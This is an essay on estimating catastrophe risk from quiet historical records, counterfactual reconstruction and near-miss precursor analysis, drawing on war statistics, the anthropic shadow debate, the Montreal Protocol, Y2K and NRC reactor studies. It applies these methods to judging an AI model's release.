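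Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, but individual gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Sixty years without such a conflict is therefore unremarkable, and Cirillo and Taleb say their data are evidence neither for nor against a change. When they scale old death tolls up to today's population, the average gap falls to 35 years. Even so, if such wars arrive at random, the chance of a gap of at least sixty years is about 18 percent.

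War deaths are hard to analyse because a few enormous wars dominate the total. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this by supposing that Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution, with the average unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line would see long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out.

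Clauset, who first published his analysis in 2018, used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He kept each war's date but gave it a death toll drawn at random from the real ones, and repeated this many times to simulate histories in which the odds of a war being large never changed. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years, compared with one every six years before that. Yet 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet. He estimates that the pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to become statistically significant. He accepts that a change may have occurred, though not a dramatic one, and that any test is weak with so few large wars.

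This result depends partly on his choice to count quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years. A second test covers only 1940 to 2003, when the pre-1940 rate implies about ten large wars. If wars arrive at random at that rate, the chance of five or fewer is about 5 percent. This test overstates the evidence that the long peace was more than chance, because it treats the earlier rate as exactly known and because people picked the starting date after seeing that the quiet began there.

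The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also thought that the peace could be luck. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted about two wars per century that engulfed the whole system of great powers, or a 2 percent chance each year, and concluded that the world would need 150 years without one to establish a trend. That matches the rule of three, since 3 divided by 0.02 is 150. He also found that countries with some reason to fight each other use force about as often as they did two centuries ago.

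Pinker had already replied to an earlier essay by Taleb. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he points out that his chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the outsized role of the largest wars. That answers the charge that he overlooked chance, but it doesn't show that the decline is real.

Later statistical work gives his side more support. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, searched the standard list of 95 wars for a turning point and found the best candidate in 1950. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, argue that this list hides the decline. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries it includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised, so it leaves out many colonial wars and makes the period look too peaceful. They used a newer list of 252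 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, about 82 wars should have begun in the following 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below one in 10,000. For wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 soldiers, about 40 were expected and 28 began, and the probability of so few by chance is about 3 percent.

War has probably become less frequent since 1950, but nobody can yet tell whether the deadliest wars have. By the lower estimates on the same list, ten wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers in the 151 years up to 1950, and four did so in the 61 years after, which is about one every 15 years in both periods. Spagat and colleagues find a clearer decline when they divide deaths by world population, but that doesn't show that wars above an absolute threshold, such as a million deaths, have become rarer.

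### The anthropic shadow

All these calculations assume that people would have been around to record a catastrophe if one had happened. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this assumption fails for the worst disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Observers can look back only on histories that allowed them to exist, so they may underestimate the danger.

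Their main example works as follows.

1. In each period there is a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption.
2. A period can therefore go three ways: no eruption (50 percent), an eruption that humanity survives (5 percent), or an eruption that ends the human story (45 percent).
3. Only the first two leave anyone to study the past, and together they make up 55 percent.
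4. In those two, the share of periods with an eruption is 5/55, or one in eleven.
5. Survivors who count past eruptions will therefore tend to find a rate of about 9 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent, or 5.5 times as high.

The deadlier a type of disaster is, the more the historical record understates its risk. If no one could survive an eruption, every observer would find a past without eruptions, however dangerous the planet was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on the historical record deserve no confidence for such events.

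Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Survivors on a dangerous planet would see few eruptions, but such a planet would very rarely have survivors. Their survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are uncommon, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving any eruption, and geologists looking back over eleven periods find one eruption. If the true chance of an eruption in each period is 50 percent, the probability of this history is 11 × (0.5 × 0.1) × 0.5^10, or about 0.05 percent. If the true chance is one in eleven, the same calculation gives 3.9 percent. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about 72 to one. The 10 percent chance of survival multiplies both results equally, so it doesn't affect this ratio, and the geologists can estimate the eruption rate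 without correcting for the fact that humanity survived.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on its volcanoes. The Martian could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, whereas the geologists could not. But both have the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion. Defenders of the shadow sometimes compare it to a fishing net with six-inch holes, which can't show whether a pond contains small fish. Thomas replies that the size of the holes is usually unrelated to the fish in the pond, while humanity's survival depends heavily on how often eruptions happen.

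An eruption can change how many people ever live. Thomas's argument assumes that people should reason about such events as they would about any other chance event, but philosophers disagree about this. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still holds that the anthropic shadow may lead humanity to underestimate natural catastrophes. He adds that a sterilising disaster may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

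Even if the anthropic shadow argument is sound, it matters only for catastrophes that would leave no one to look back. Cold War estimates put the casualties of a nuclear war in the hundreds of millions, so most of humanity would have survived to record it. Most people would also survive an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million. The argument could apply to human extinction caused by AI, but it would change little for recent releases. At most it would cancel the reassurance from two years without a catastrophe, which is a factor of about 1.02.

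### When a quiet record is informative

A surgeon who has performed an operation 3,000 times without a death can tell the next patient that the risk is probably below 0.1 percent. This record is informative because it covers many independent trials and the patient faces only one more. Dividing a record of years into months adds no information. The 81 years since 1945 contain 972 months, which puts the upper limit on the risk at 0.3 percent a month, but that is still 3.7 percent a year.

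An AI developer might count users instead of years. If a million people use a model for a year and none causes a catastrophe, the ceiling is three in a million per user. That is a low risk for any one user, but if another million people use the model the next year, the ceiling allows for three catastrophes. The users also may not be independent trials. If someone publishes a way around the model's safeguards, everyone who wants to misuse the model can do so at once, and the record of the first million users is a poor guide to what happens next.

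Frequent smaller events of the same kind can make up for the rarity of large ones. Spagat and colleagues could detect a decline because they had dozens of wars to count, and the evidence for it faded as they raised the size threshold. Even for wars of above-median size, their test had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall. Applying a result from small events to large ones requires a reason to think both have the same causes. The pattern Clauset found in the sizes of wars held only above about 7,000 battle deaths, which suggests smaller wars may arise differently.

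A long record is also more useful if the hazard has stayed roughly stable, and the nuclear hazard probably has not. According to Katzenstein, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 warheads in total in the 1980s, while all nuclear states together had about 13,400 in 2020. The ceiling of 3.7 percent applies to the average over the whole period, so some years may have been far worse. If the annual risk had been 10 percent for one decade and 0.1 percent in the other years, the chance of no catastrophe over the whole period would still have been about one in three. AI capabilities change faster than arsenals do, so a year without a catastrophe is evidence mainly about that year's models, safeguards and attackers.

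## Reconstructing what would have happened without the technology

A short period without a catastrophe is consistent with many levels of risk, so anyone judging a technology's effect has to rely mainly on reconstructing what would have happened without it. Historians call this counterfactual analysis, and many of them distrust it. E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, defends the method but warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", alternative pasts that people construct to support what they already believe. A developer, for example, has an obvious motive to believe that a rival would soon have released the same model anyway.

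Anyone judging a release needs a counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) were the first to set out systematic rules for telling good reconstructions from bad ones, and Levy revised and extended them.

### From the point of change to the outcome

One of Levy's main examples is the claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. Anyone who makes this claim has to say exactly what changes. Gavrilo Princip could have fired and missed, he could have killed only the archduke's wife Sophie, or nobody could have tried to kill either of them. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. The person making the claim also has to say exactly what "no war" means, since it could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia that summer, or no world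 war for years.

The change should also be as small as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal-rewrite rule. Imagining that the assassination failed fits this rule because the plot nearly did fail, and Levy thinks failure was more likely than success beforehand. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would be a poor starting point for asking whether the Cold War was avoidable, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed much else too.

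Options that leaders seriously considered and narrowly rejected are good places for an alternative history to begin. If minutes show that a company's board almost voted to delay a model, for example, the judge can reasonably compare the actual release with a later one. But if leaders rejected an option because it cost too much, the judge has to change the costs as well as the decision. If the company needed the model's revenue to survive, the judge would have to explain how it could have afforded to wait.

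The judge traces the consequences one link at a time, starting from the point of change. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (2025) treats causal claims in history as claims about how one variable depends on another. It is useful to write each link the same way, as a claim that if one thing had been different, another would have been different too. The assumptions behind the links must not contradict one another, a requirement philosophers call cotenability.

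Each link then needs support from outside the story. The political scientist Frank Harvey, whose work Levy discusses, asked whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 US presidential election. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and US intelligence failures, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Tetlock and Belkin want links to agree with well-established theories and statistical patterns. Levy relaxes this rule because international relations has few reliable laws, and he accepts documents and case studies where statistics are missing. Estimating what would have happened is much easier in American football, where analysts have enough past games to estimate a team's chance of winning from any point in a game.

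The judge must also ask what else would have led to the same result. People often cite the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965 as a cause of the US escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said Pleikus were like streetcars, because another would soon come along. Levy uses the same idea against Richard Ned Lebow, who argued that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917 and made war much less likely. Levy finds this future so plausible that Germany's leaders would have foreseen it, and he thinks they would have started a war to prevent it.

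Finally, the author of a good account states what would refute it. Tetlock and Belkin require a counterfactual to have testable implications in the actual world. Levy's reply to Lebow depends on German leaders having feared Russia's growth enough to fight over it, so letters or minutes showing that they were relaxed about it would count heavily against his reply. Levy also recommends judging each account against its best rival, since an account can seem convincing until someone presents the rival with equal care.

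### Removing a whole technology

The minimal-rewrite rule is hard to satisfy when the counterfactual removes a technology. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to calculate how the American economy would have developed without railways. He assumed that the country would have dug more canals and developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that this was contradictory, because a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Levy allows that laws or political pressure might have blocked railways but not cars, but then the account would have to include those laws and explain where they came from.

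The claim that a third world war would have come without the atomic bomb is weak because it requires imagining a world that knew nuclear physics but never built the weapon. A scenario in which the technology only arrives later is usually easier to defend. A judge who imagines Anthropic releasing Mythos Preview a year later has to change one company's decision and trace the effects for about a year, while imagining a world without language models would require undoing a decade of research at many companies and universities.

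Imagining a world without a technology is useful for testing a theory. Levy calls such worlds "miracle" counterfactuals when nobody has to explain how they came about, and he has no objection to using them to work out what a theory implies. They are much less useful for judging what one decision changed.

### Long chains

Suppose someone argues that a release prevented a disaster. They say that without it, defenders would have started work a year later, a flaw in power station software would have stayed unpatched, a hostile group would have found it, the group would have used it in midwinter, and the blackout would have killed a million people. Even if each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance of happening given the previous ones, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. The last step is far less likely than 80 percent, and if its chance is 1 percent, the chance of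 the whole sequence falls to 0.4 percent.

Small errors in estimating the probability of each link compound over a chain of events. If one expert gives each of five links a 70 percent chance of holding and another gives each 90 percent, their estimates for the whole chain are 17 percent and 59 percent, which differ by a factor of more than three.

The disaster could still have happened even if a link in the chain had broken. If other routes would have produced it in 20 percent of those cases, its total probability is 46 percent. Multiplying the links gives only the probability that the disaster would have happened through this particular chain.

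Levy advises keeping counterfactuals short for these reasons, and because longer ones give other events more time to intervene. He allows some exceptions, such as the overall level of the stock market, which is easier to predict over the long term than over the short term. Likewise, a judge might be fairly sure that several companies would have had models as capable as Mythos Preview by 2030, but not know which company would have built one next.

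### Vivid alternatives

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but often makes it more convincing. Dividing a general possibility into specific ones can similarly make it seem more likely. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied this effect among professional observers of world politics.

In one experiment, experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and judged how likely it had been, on each day, to end peacefully or more violently. When they judged the violent endings as a single group, the two probabilities added up to only slightly more than 100 percent. Experts also judged six narrower kinds of violent ending, divided for instance by whether the fighting spread beyond Cuba and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The probabilities of these six endings and of peace added up to well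 over 100 percent. A second experiment, on alternatives to the rise of Western power, had the same result.

For example, suppose an expert puts the chance of peace in 1962 at 75 percent and the chance of war at 25 percent. Asked about six kinds of war in turn, the expert can picture each one and gives each 10 percent. War now has 60 percent, and the total is 135 percent. The expert has made a mistake, but the total doesn't show where, and the true chance of war may have been closer to 25 percent or to 60 percent.

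The same paper found the opposite tendency in experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics and preferred settled explanations. They were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. In debates about AI, someone convinced that technology always spreads quickly might dismiss evidence that a particular release mattered.

An advocate can exploit unpacking in either direction by listing ten detailed ways a release might have led to disaster, or ten ways the world would have been worse off without it. A judge can reduce this effect by asking for the probability of a whole group of outcomes before dividing it, dividing the good outcomes as finely as the bad ones, and making the probabilities add up to 100 percent. Tetlock and Lebow suggest asking both why things happened as they did and how they could have gone differently, then reconciling the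 answers.

### The atmosphere without the Montreal Protocol

Atmospheric scientists have come closer than anyone else to a dependable account of an alternative history. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine in the upper atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and scientists have since simulated what would have happened without the agreement.

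Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...*, assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. They fed this into a model that calculates sunlight, chemistry and air movements together. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing within five years because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that create the Antarctic ozone hole. The collapse surprised the researchers, which is a good sign that it came from the equations rather than their expectations.

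Egorova, Sedlacek and colleagues (2023), in *Montreal Protocol's impact on the ozone layer and climate*, repeated the exercise with a newer model that also simulates the oceans. They simulated the years 1980 to 2100 three times with the limits and three times without. In the runs without the limits, about 80 percent of the ozone was gone by the end of the century, closely matching earlier work.

The agreement is possible because scientists can check almost every link in the causal chain against the actual world. They have measured the relevant reactions in laboratories, and they monitor chlorine and ozone in the air and ultraviolet radiation at the ground. The Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985 and later traced to these chemicals, shows the same process. Researchers can also run the same model with the limits in place and compare its output with observations. Egorova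 and colleagues mention that models and measurements currently disagree about how well the ozone layer is recovering, but that disagreement concerns a gradual recovery, while the simulations without the treaty predict the loss of most of the layer.

Nobody can check in this way how much of the regulated gases people would have gone on to produce. Both teams assumed growth of 3 percent a year, which explains part of their agreement. In the 2023 simulation, ground-level concentrations of these gases rise by 3 percent a year from 1987 and reach about 28 times their initial level by 2100. At 1 percent a year, they would only have tripled.

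Governments would also very probably have acted as the ozone layer disappeared. The United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, and a worsening ozone hole would have strengthened the case for a treaty. The simulations leave out what Levy calls a redirecting event, which would have brought history back towards its actual course. They show very well what the chemicals would have done, but to find out how much difference the 1987 agreement made, researchers would have to compare it with a treaty signed five or ten years later.

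Results for the recent past are less vulnerable to this objection because they require fewer years of assumed growth. Some simulations use recorded winds and temperatures. In these simulations, without the treaty, a deep ozone hole would have opened over the Arctic in the weather conditions of 2011, and by 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger than it was.

Researchers agree less about the climate. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, but losing ozone cools the surface, and the net effect depends on how a model treats each process. Egorova and colleagues found up to 2.5°C of extra warming by 2100, which they attribute to the chemicals' direct greenhouse effect. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, by Young, Harper and colleagues, also considers damage to plants. According to E&E News' *Ozone hole could have killed plants and raised temps*, they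 estimated that by the end of the century vegetation would absorb only about 15 percent as much carbon as it does with the treaty. Their total is also around 2.5°C, but 1.7°C of it comes from the greenhouse effect and roughly 0.8°C from carbon that damaged plants would not have absorbed. The totals match only because the two teams counted different things. Adding the plant effect to the larger greenhouse estimate would give about 3.3°C.

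### The year 2000 problem

In the early decades of computing, programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would have read the year 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, organisations worldwide spent more than 300 billion dollars finding and repairing the faulty code. When the date came, there were only scattered failures. The United States temporarily could not process pictures from some spy satellites, and a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

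People who worked on the Y2K repairs tend to see the uneventful New Year as proof that they succeeded, while sceptics see it as proof that there was little to repair. The sceptics point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent far less and had no worse trouble. Defenders of the spending reply that such countries depended less on computers, but this is a weak argument for South Korea, which used computers heavily by then. They also reply that these countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. This objection is more serious, because if it is right, the low-spending countries do not show what would have happened if nobody had spent the money.

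Part of the dispute arises because "without the repairs" is ambiguous. It could mean that every organisation left its code alone and had no plan, or that each one waited to see what broke and then fixed it. The countries that spent little are better evidence about the second case than the first. Both sides could also be right about different parts of the spending. Repairs to the central systems of banks and telephone companies may have prevented serious disruption, while many of the checks on office equipment probably prevented nothing.

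Better evidence was available at the time. Many teams copied unrepaired programs and set the computer's clock forward to January 2000 to see what would happen. A large collection of these results, including how long each fault took to fix, would have served the same purpose as the chlorine measurements in the ozone case. But organisations ran the tests to repair their own systems and had little reason to pool the results. Even a full collection would not have shown how failures in different organisations might have made one another worse.

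Doing nothing would probably have been expensive, and much of the spending was probably unnecessary. None of this evidence is enough to usefully estimate the probability that unrepaired software would have killed large numbers of people. If no major attack follows, people could easily have the same argument about the flaws that defenders found with Mythos Preview, unless somebody records which of those flaws attackers could have used and how much harm they could have done.

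### Simultaneous invention and lead time

A judge who thinks someone else would have supplied a technology later needs to estimate how much later. Independent inventions of the same thing are useful evidence. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, which suggests that the telephone would have arrived at about the same time without Bell. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently.

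A list of inventions made by more than one person overstates how quickly a second inventor usually follows, because it leaves out cases in which nobody did. It is also often unclear whether the inventions were independent. Historians still argue, for example, about whether Bell learned something from Gray's telephone filing. Once the first inventor publishes, others usually copy the result or move on to something else, so nobody finds out when they would have made the invention on their own.

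Secret inventions avoid this last problem. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method that lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who knew nothing of his work, invented essentially the same method in 1977, so Cocks was about four years ahead. His colleague Malcolm Williamson was about two years ahead with a related method, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

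One gap between two inventors is only a single observation, and chance could have made it much longer or shorter. A simple model helps here. Suppose that k teams work independently and that each has the same constant rate of success, λ per year. Once the first team succeeds, k − 1 remain, and the average wait for the second success is

1 / ((k − 1)λ)

With λ at 0.2, the first team's average lead is one year if there are six teams and five years if there are only two. The number of serious competitors just before an invention can therefore be as informative as the date the second team finished.

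This calculation treats the other teams' rates as unchanged by the first success. But a public success tends to make rivals hurry, so the observed gap is often shorter than the true lead time. For an AI model, the most useful evidence is from before the release, such as rivals' budgets, hiring and plans for training runs. A judge also has to check that the second version had the same capability, since a rival that matches a model's general test scores may still be worse at writing exploits.

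### Retrospective technology assessment

In the 1970s, scholars tried to make this kind of work a regular practice. The US Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies, and some historians thought assessors could improve their methods by practising on old technologies whose effects were already known. The National Science Foundation funded retrospective assessments of technologies including the telephone and the transatlantic telegraph cable. The historian Joel Tarr edited a collection on the approach and studied American sewers.

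Many American cities piped in water before they had sewers. Households used much more water, and their cesspools overflowed. The cities then built sewers, which made their own streets and homes cleaner but often emptied into rivers that supplied other cities' drinking water. Typhoid increased in some cities downstream until they began to filter and chlorinate their water, mostly in the early twentieth century. Someone who assessed the sewers only by their effects on the cities that built them, or only by their effects up to 1890, would have reached a different verdict from someone who included the cities downstream and continued to 1920.

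Tracing these effects is easier than working out the net result. To estimate how many deaths the sewers prevented or caused, an assessor has to decide what the cities would have done with their waste instead. Some engineers at the time wanted to spread sewage on farmland, so the assessor could use that as the comparison instead of inventing one. The effect on typhoid would then depend on how much land each city could have bought and how well it would have kept the sewage out of wells and streams.

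## Estimating risk from near misses

A near miss is an event that did not cause a catastrophe but would have if one or more further things had gone wrong. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so an evaluator may have many to count even when no catastrophe has occurred. Each one also shows part of how a catastrophe could happen, which the evaluator would otherwise have to imagine.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pioneered the use of near misses to estimate probabilities. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The programme had good data from the start because the law already required plants to report every failure of a safety function, and NRC inspectors at each plant would notice if one went unreported (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

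### From an incident report to a probability

Analysts start by screening the reports. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 for the programme's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They selected 529 for detailed review and classed 169 of those as precursors, meaning events that could have been part of a chain leading to severe damage to a reactor's core.

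The analysts then mark the failures on an event tree, a diagram that starts from a disturbance and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Each path ends with the reactor core either safe or damaged. The first trees covered four disturbances: loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, loss of outside electricity, a small coolant leak and a break in a steam line.

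One precursor occurred at the Maine Yankee plant in February 1973. After an ice storm, staff found that a valve supplying water to one emergency pump would not open, and that a second pump's valve would open only partly. No accident followed because the reactor had no leak and did not need the pumps. In the tree for a small leak, the plant needs the pumps, and the core could overheat without them.

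The last step is to calculate how likely the missing failures were. The analysts recorded the Maine Yankee fault as lasting 360 hours, about 4 percent of a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor has a small leak once in 100 years and that staff had an even chance of freeing a valve in time. The chance of a leak during those hours would then have been about 0.04 percent, and the frozen valves would have added half of that, about 1 in 5,000, to the probability of core damage.

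If a disturbance does occur, the analysts calculate the probability that core damage would follow, given what had already failed. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. At one in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 a "significant" one. The initial screening now removes about 85 percent of reports.

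### The dispute over the first estimate

To estimate the yearly risk, Minarick and Kukielka added up the probabilities for the most serious precursors and divided by 432, the total number of years American reactors had run. They put the rate of severe core damage between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. In a country with 70 reactors, that would mean an accident every three to eight years.

Three events accounted for most of the total. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because its core was damaged, and it alone contributed 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 counted as 0.39, and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 counted as 0.25.

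The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the study and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, explains why the two sides differed. The institute gave plants credit for improvements they made after Three Mile Island, although the estimate covered only the years up to the accident. It also included other countries and later years, which spread the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years, but it did not look for more precursors in the added years.

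The institute also had much more faith in operators' ability to improvise. It estimated a 0.36 percent chance that the Browns Ferry fire would damage the core, compared with the study's estimate of 39 percent.

Minogue's office had sponsored the study, so he was not neutral. But his comparison was fair. He put the two sets of figures on the same basis and found that they differed by a factor of four to seven. The factor of 30 seems to have come from leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the totals for the other events. The NRC's advisory committee expected large differences to remain even if both sides used the same event trees, because so much depended on judgment.

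American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another severely damaged core. Even the low end of the first estimate would imply about seven damaged cores over that time. The rate may always have been lower than estimated, or it may have fallen because plants changed their equipment and training after 1979. The programme's estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate.

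Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), who worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, reviewed the study in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. They advised readers to treat the total as a rough indicator of the industry's past performance, but thought the method was reasonable for deciding which events mattered most. Even a perfectly accurate total would not have measured catastrophic risk, because the study did not look beyond core damage. At Three Mile Island, the core was damaged, but the building around the reactor kept almost all the radioactive material inside.

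### Turning near misses into a yearly risk

The same arithmetic works for any technology. Suppose a technology has three near misses in ten years, and analysts put their chances of becoming a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. These add up to 0.031, which is 0.0031 a year, or about 0.3 percent. For near misses with probabilities p₁ to pₙ over T years, the formula is

hazard rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

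*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning behind the precursor method. A full risk assessment adds up every possible sequence of failures, each weighted by how likely it is to begin. The precursor method uses the sequences that actually began as a sample of all the possible ones.

Ten years without a catastrophe would alone rule out only risks above about 26 percent a year. The near misses give a much more precise figure, but all the extra precision comes from the analysts' three probabilities. With so few events, chance also has a large effect. If the 1-in-50 event had fallen outside that decade, the estimate would have been 0.11 percent, and if there had been two such events, it would have been 0.51 percent.

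Double counting can make a risk estimate too high. Suppose emergencies occur once every ten years and the backup system is out of order 2 percent of the time. The risk of an accident, meaning an emergency while the backup is broken, is then 0.2 percent a year. An analyst can reach that figure either by giving each emergency a 2 percent chance of occurring while the backup was broken, or by calculating the chance of an emergency during each outage. Adding the two results gives 0.4 percent because it counts the same accidents twice.

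Minogue therefore argued that only events with an actual disturbance should count towards the yearly rate. In the example with three near misses, suppose the 1-in-100 event was a broken backup found during a routine inspection, and the other two were emergencies. Leaving out the broken backup lowers the estimate from 0.31 to 0.21 percent a year. Wheatley and colleagues add that counting an actual accident as 1 also inflates the total, because the same circumstances would not always lead to an accident. For example, the valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island might have closed.

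Unreported events have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. The minutes of the NRC's advisory committee, ACRS (1983), record that a second look at a tenth of the reports turned up four more precursors, which suggested that the study had found about 83 percent of them. Assuming the missing near misses were similar to the three counted, the estimate would rise to 0.37 percent a year if those three were 83 percent of the true number, and to 0.62 percent if they were half.

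The severity of the missing events matters more than their number. Ten unreported events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each would raise the estimate to 0.41 percent, but a single one with a probability of 1 in 10 would raise it to 1.3 percent. The NRC's study made a mistake of this kind with a 1977 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the emergency water supply was cut back, as also happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. According to ACRS, the study gave the event a low probability because the plant reported too little about the cutback.

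All these figures describe the risk in the actual world. To estimate how much a release changed that risk, a judge must also consider which near misses would have happened without it. If only the 1-in-50 event depended on the release, the release added 0.2 percentage points a year. But if defenders also used the new capability to repair a flaw that would otherwise have led to an event with a 1-in-40 chance of catastrophe, the release also removed 0.25 points a year and so lowered the risk overall. Judges can easily miss this reduction because nobody reports near misses that were prevented.

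### Asking how an event could have been worse

In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, recommends starting from an actual event and changing it in small, plausible steps to see how much worse it could have been. The method is meant to find dangers that past events only partly revealed. Psychologists call a thought about how things could have gone worse a downward counterfactual, and one about how they could have gone better an upward counterfactual. After an accident, people mostly think about how they could have prevented it, which is an upward counterfactual.

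The earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 also flooded the nearby Fukushima Daini plant. Wheatley and colleagues call Daini a true near miss. One of its four outside power lines survived, and its operators used that power with great skill to prevent core damage. In a downward search, an analyst would consider what would have happened if the last line had failed too, or if the operators had been less skilful.

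The method can also reveal a new kind of danger. In December 1994 hijackers seized an Air France plane in Algiers, and French commandos stormed it at Marseille. Officials had information that the hijackers intended to bring it down over Paris. Anyone who had then asked how the hijacking could have ended worse might have realized, more than six years before the attacks of September 2001, that an airliner could be used as a weapon against a city.

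An analyst with enough imagination can turn almost any incident into a catastrophe, so this kind of search does not produce a probability. It is more useful for suggesting branches that an event tree lacks. Wheatley and colleagues report that even the NRC's models failed to capture 30 percent of the precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

### Evidence of danger and of protection

A near miss shows both that danger arose and that something stopped it. People who disagree about the Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack, for example, often agree on what happened but differ over which of these facts matters more.

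Suppose a judge expects a dangerous situation once every ten years and is already sure that a safeguard works 99 percent of the time. Five such situations occur in the first ten years, and the safeguard stops them all. The judge's estimate of the risk still rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, because the danger arises five times as often as expected.

The other judge reasons just as correctly from the same record, but initially thought the safeguard was equally likely to work 99 percent of the time or half the time. This judge first put the risk at about 2.6 percent a year. A safeguard that works half the time would have had about a 3 percent chance of stopping all five situations, so the judge becomes nearly certain that this one works 99 percent of the time. The estimated risk falls to 1.3 percent, even though the danger arises more often.

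The second judge's reassurance is reasonable only if the safeguard will still be there next time. It would be unreasonable if the five situations had ended well because of the weather, or because somebody happened to be working late. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people often fail to distinguish lasting safeguards from luck.

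In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather that could wreck it. Those who knew that the rover had come through such weather unharmed before were much more likely to drive than those who did not. The participants already knew the odds of damage, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses make the same odds feel less threatening. In another experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission much more favourably when the mission had escaped disaster by luck than when the same decisions had ended in the loss of the spacecraft.

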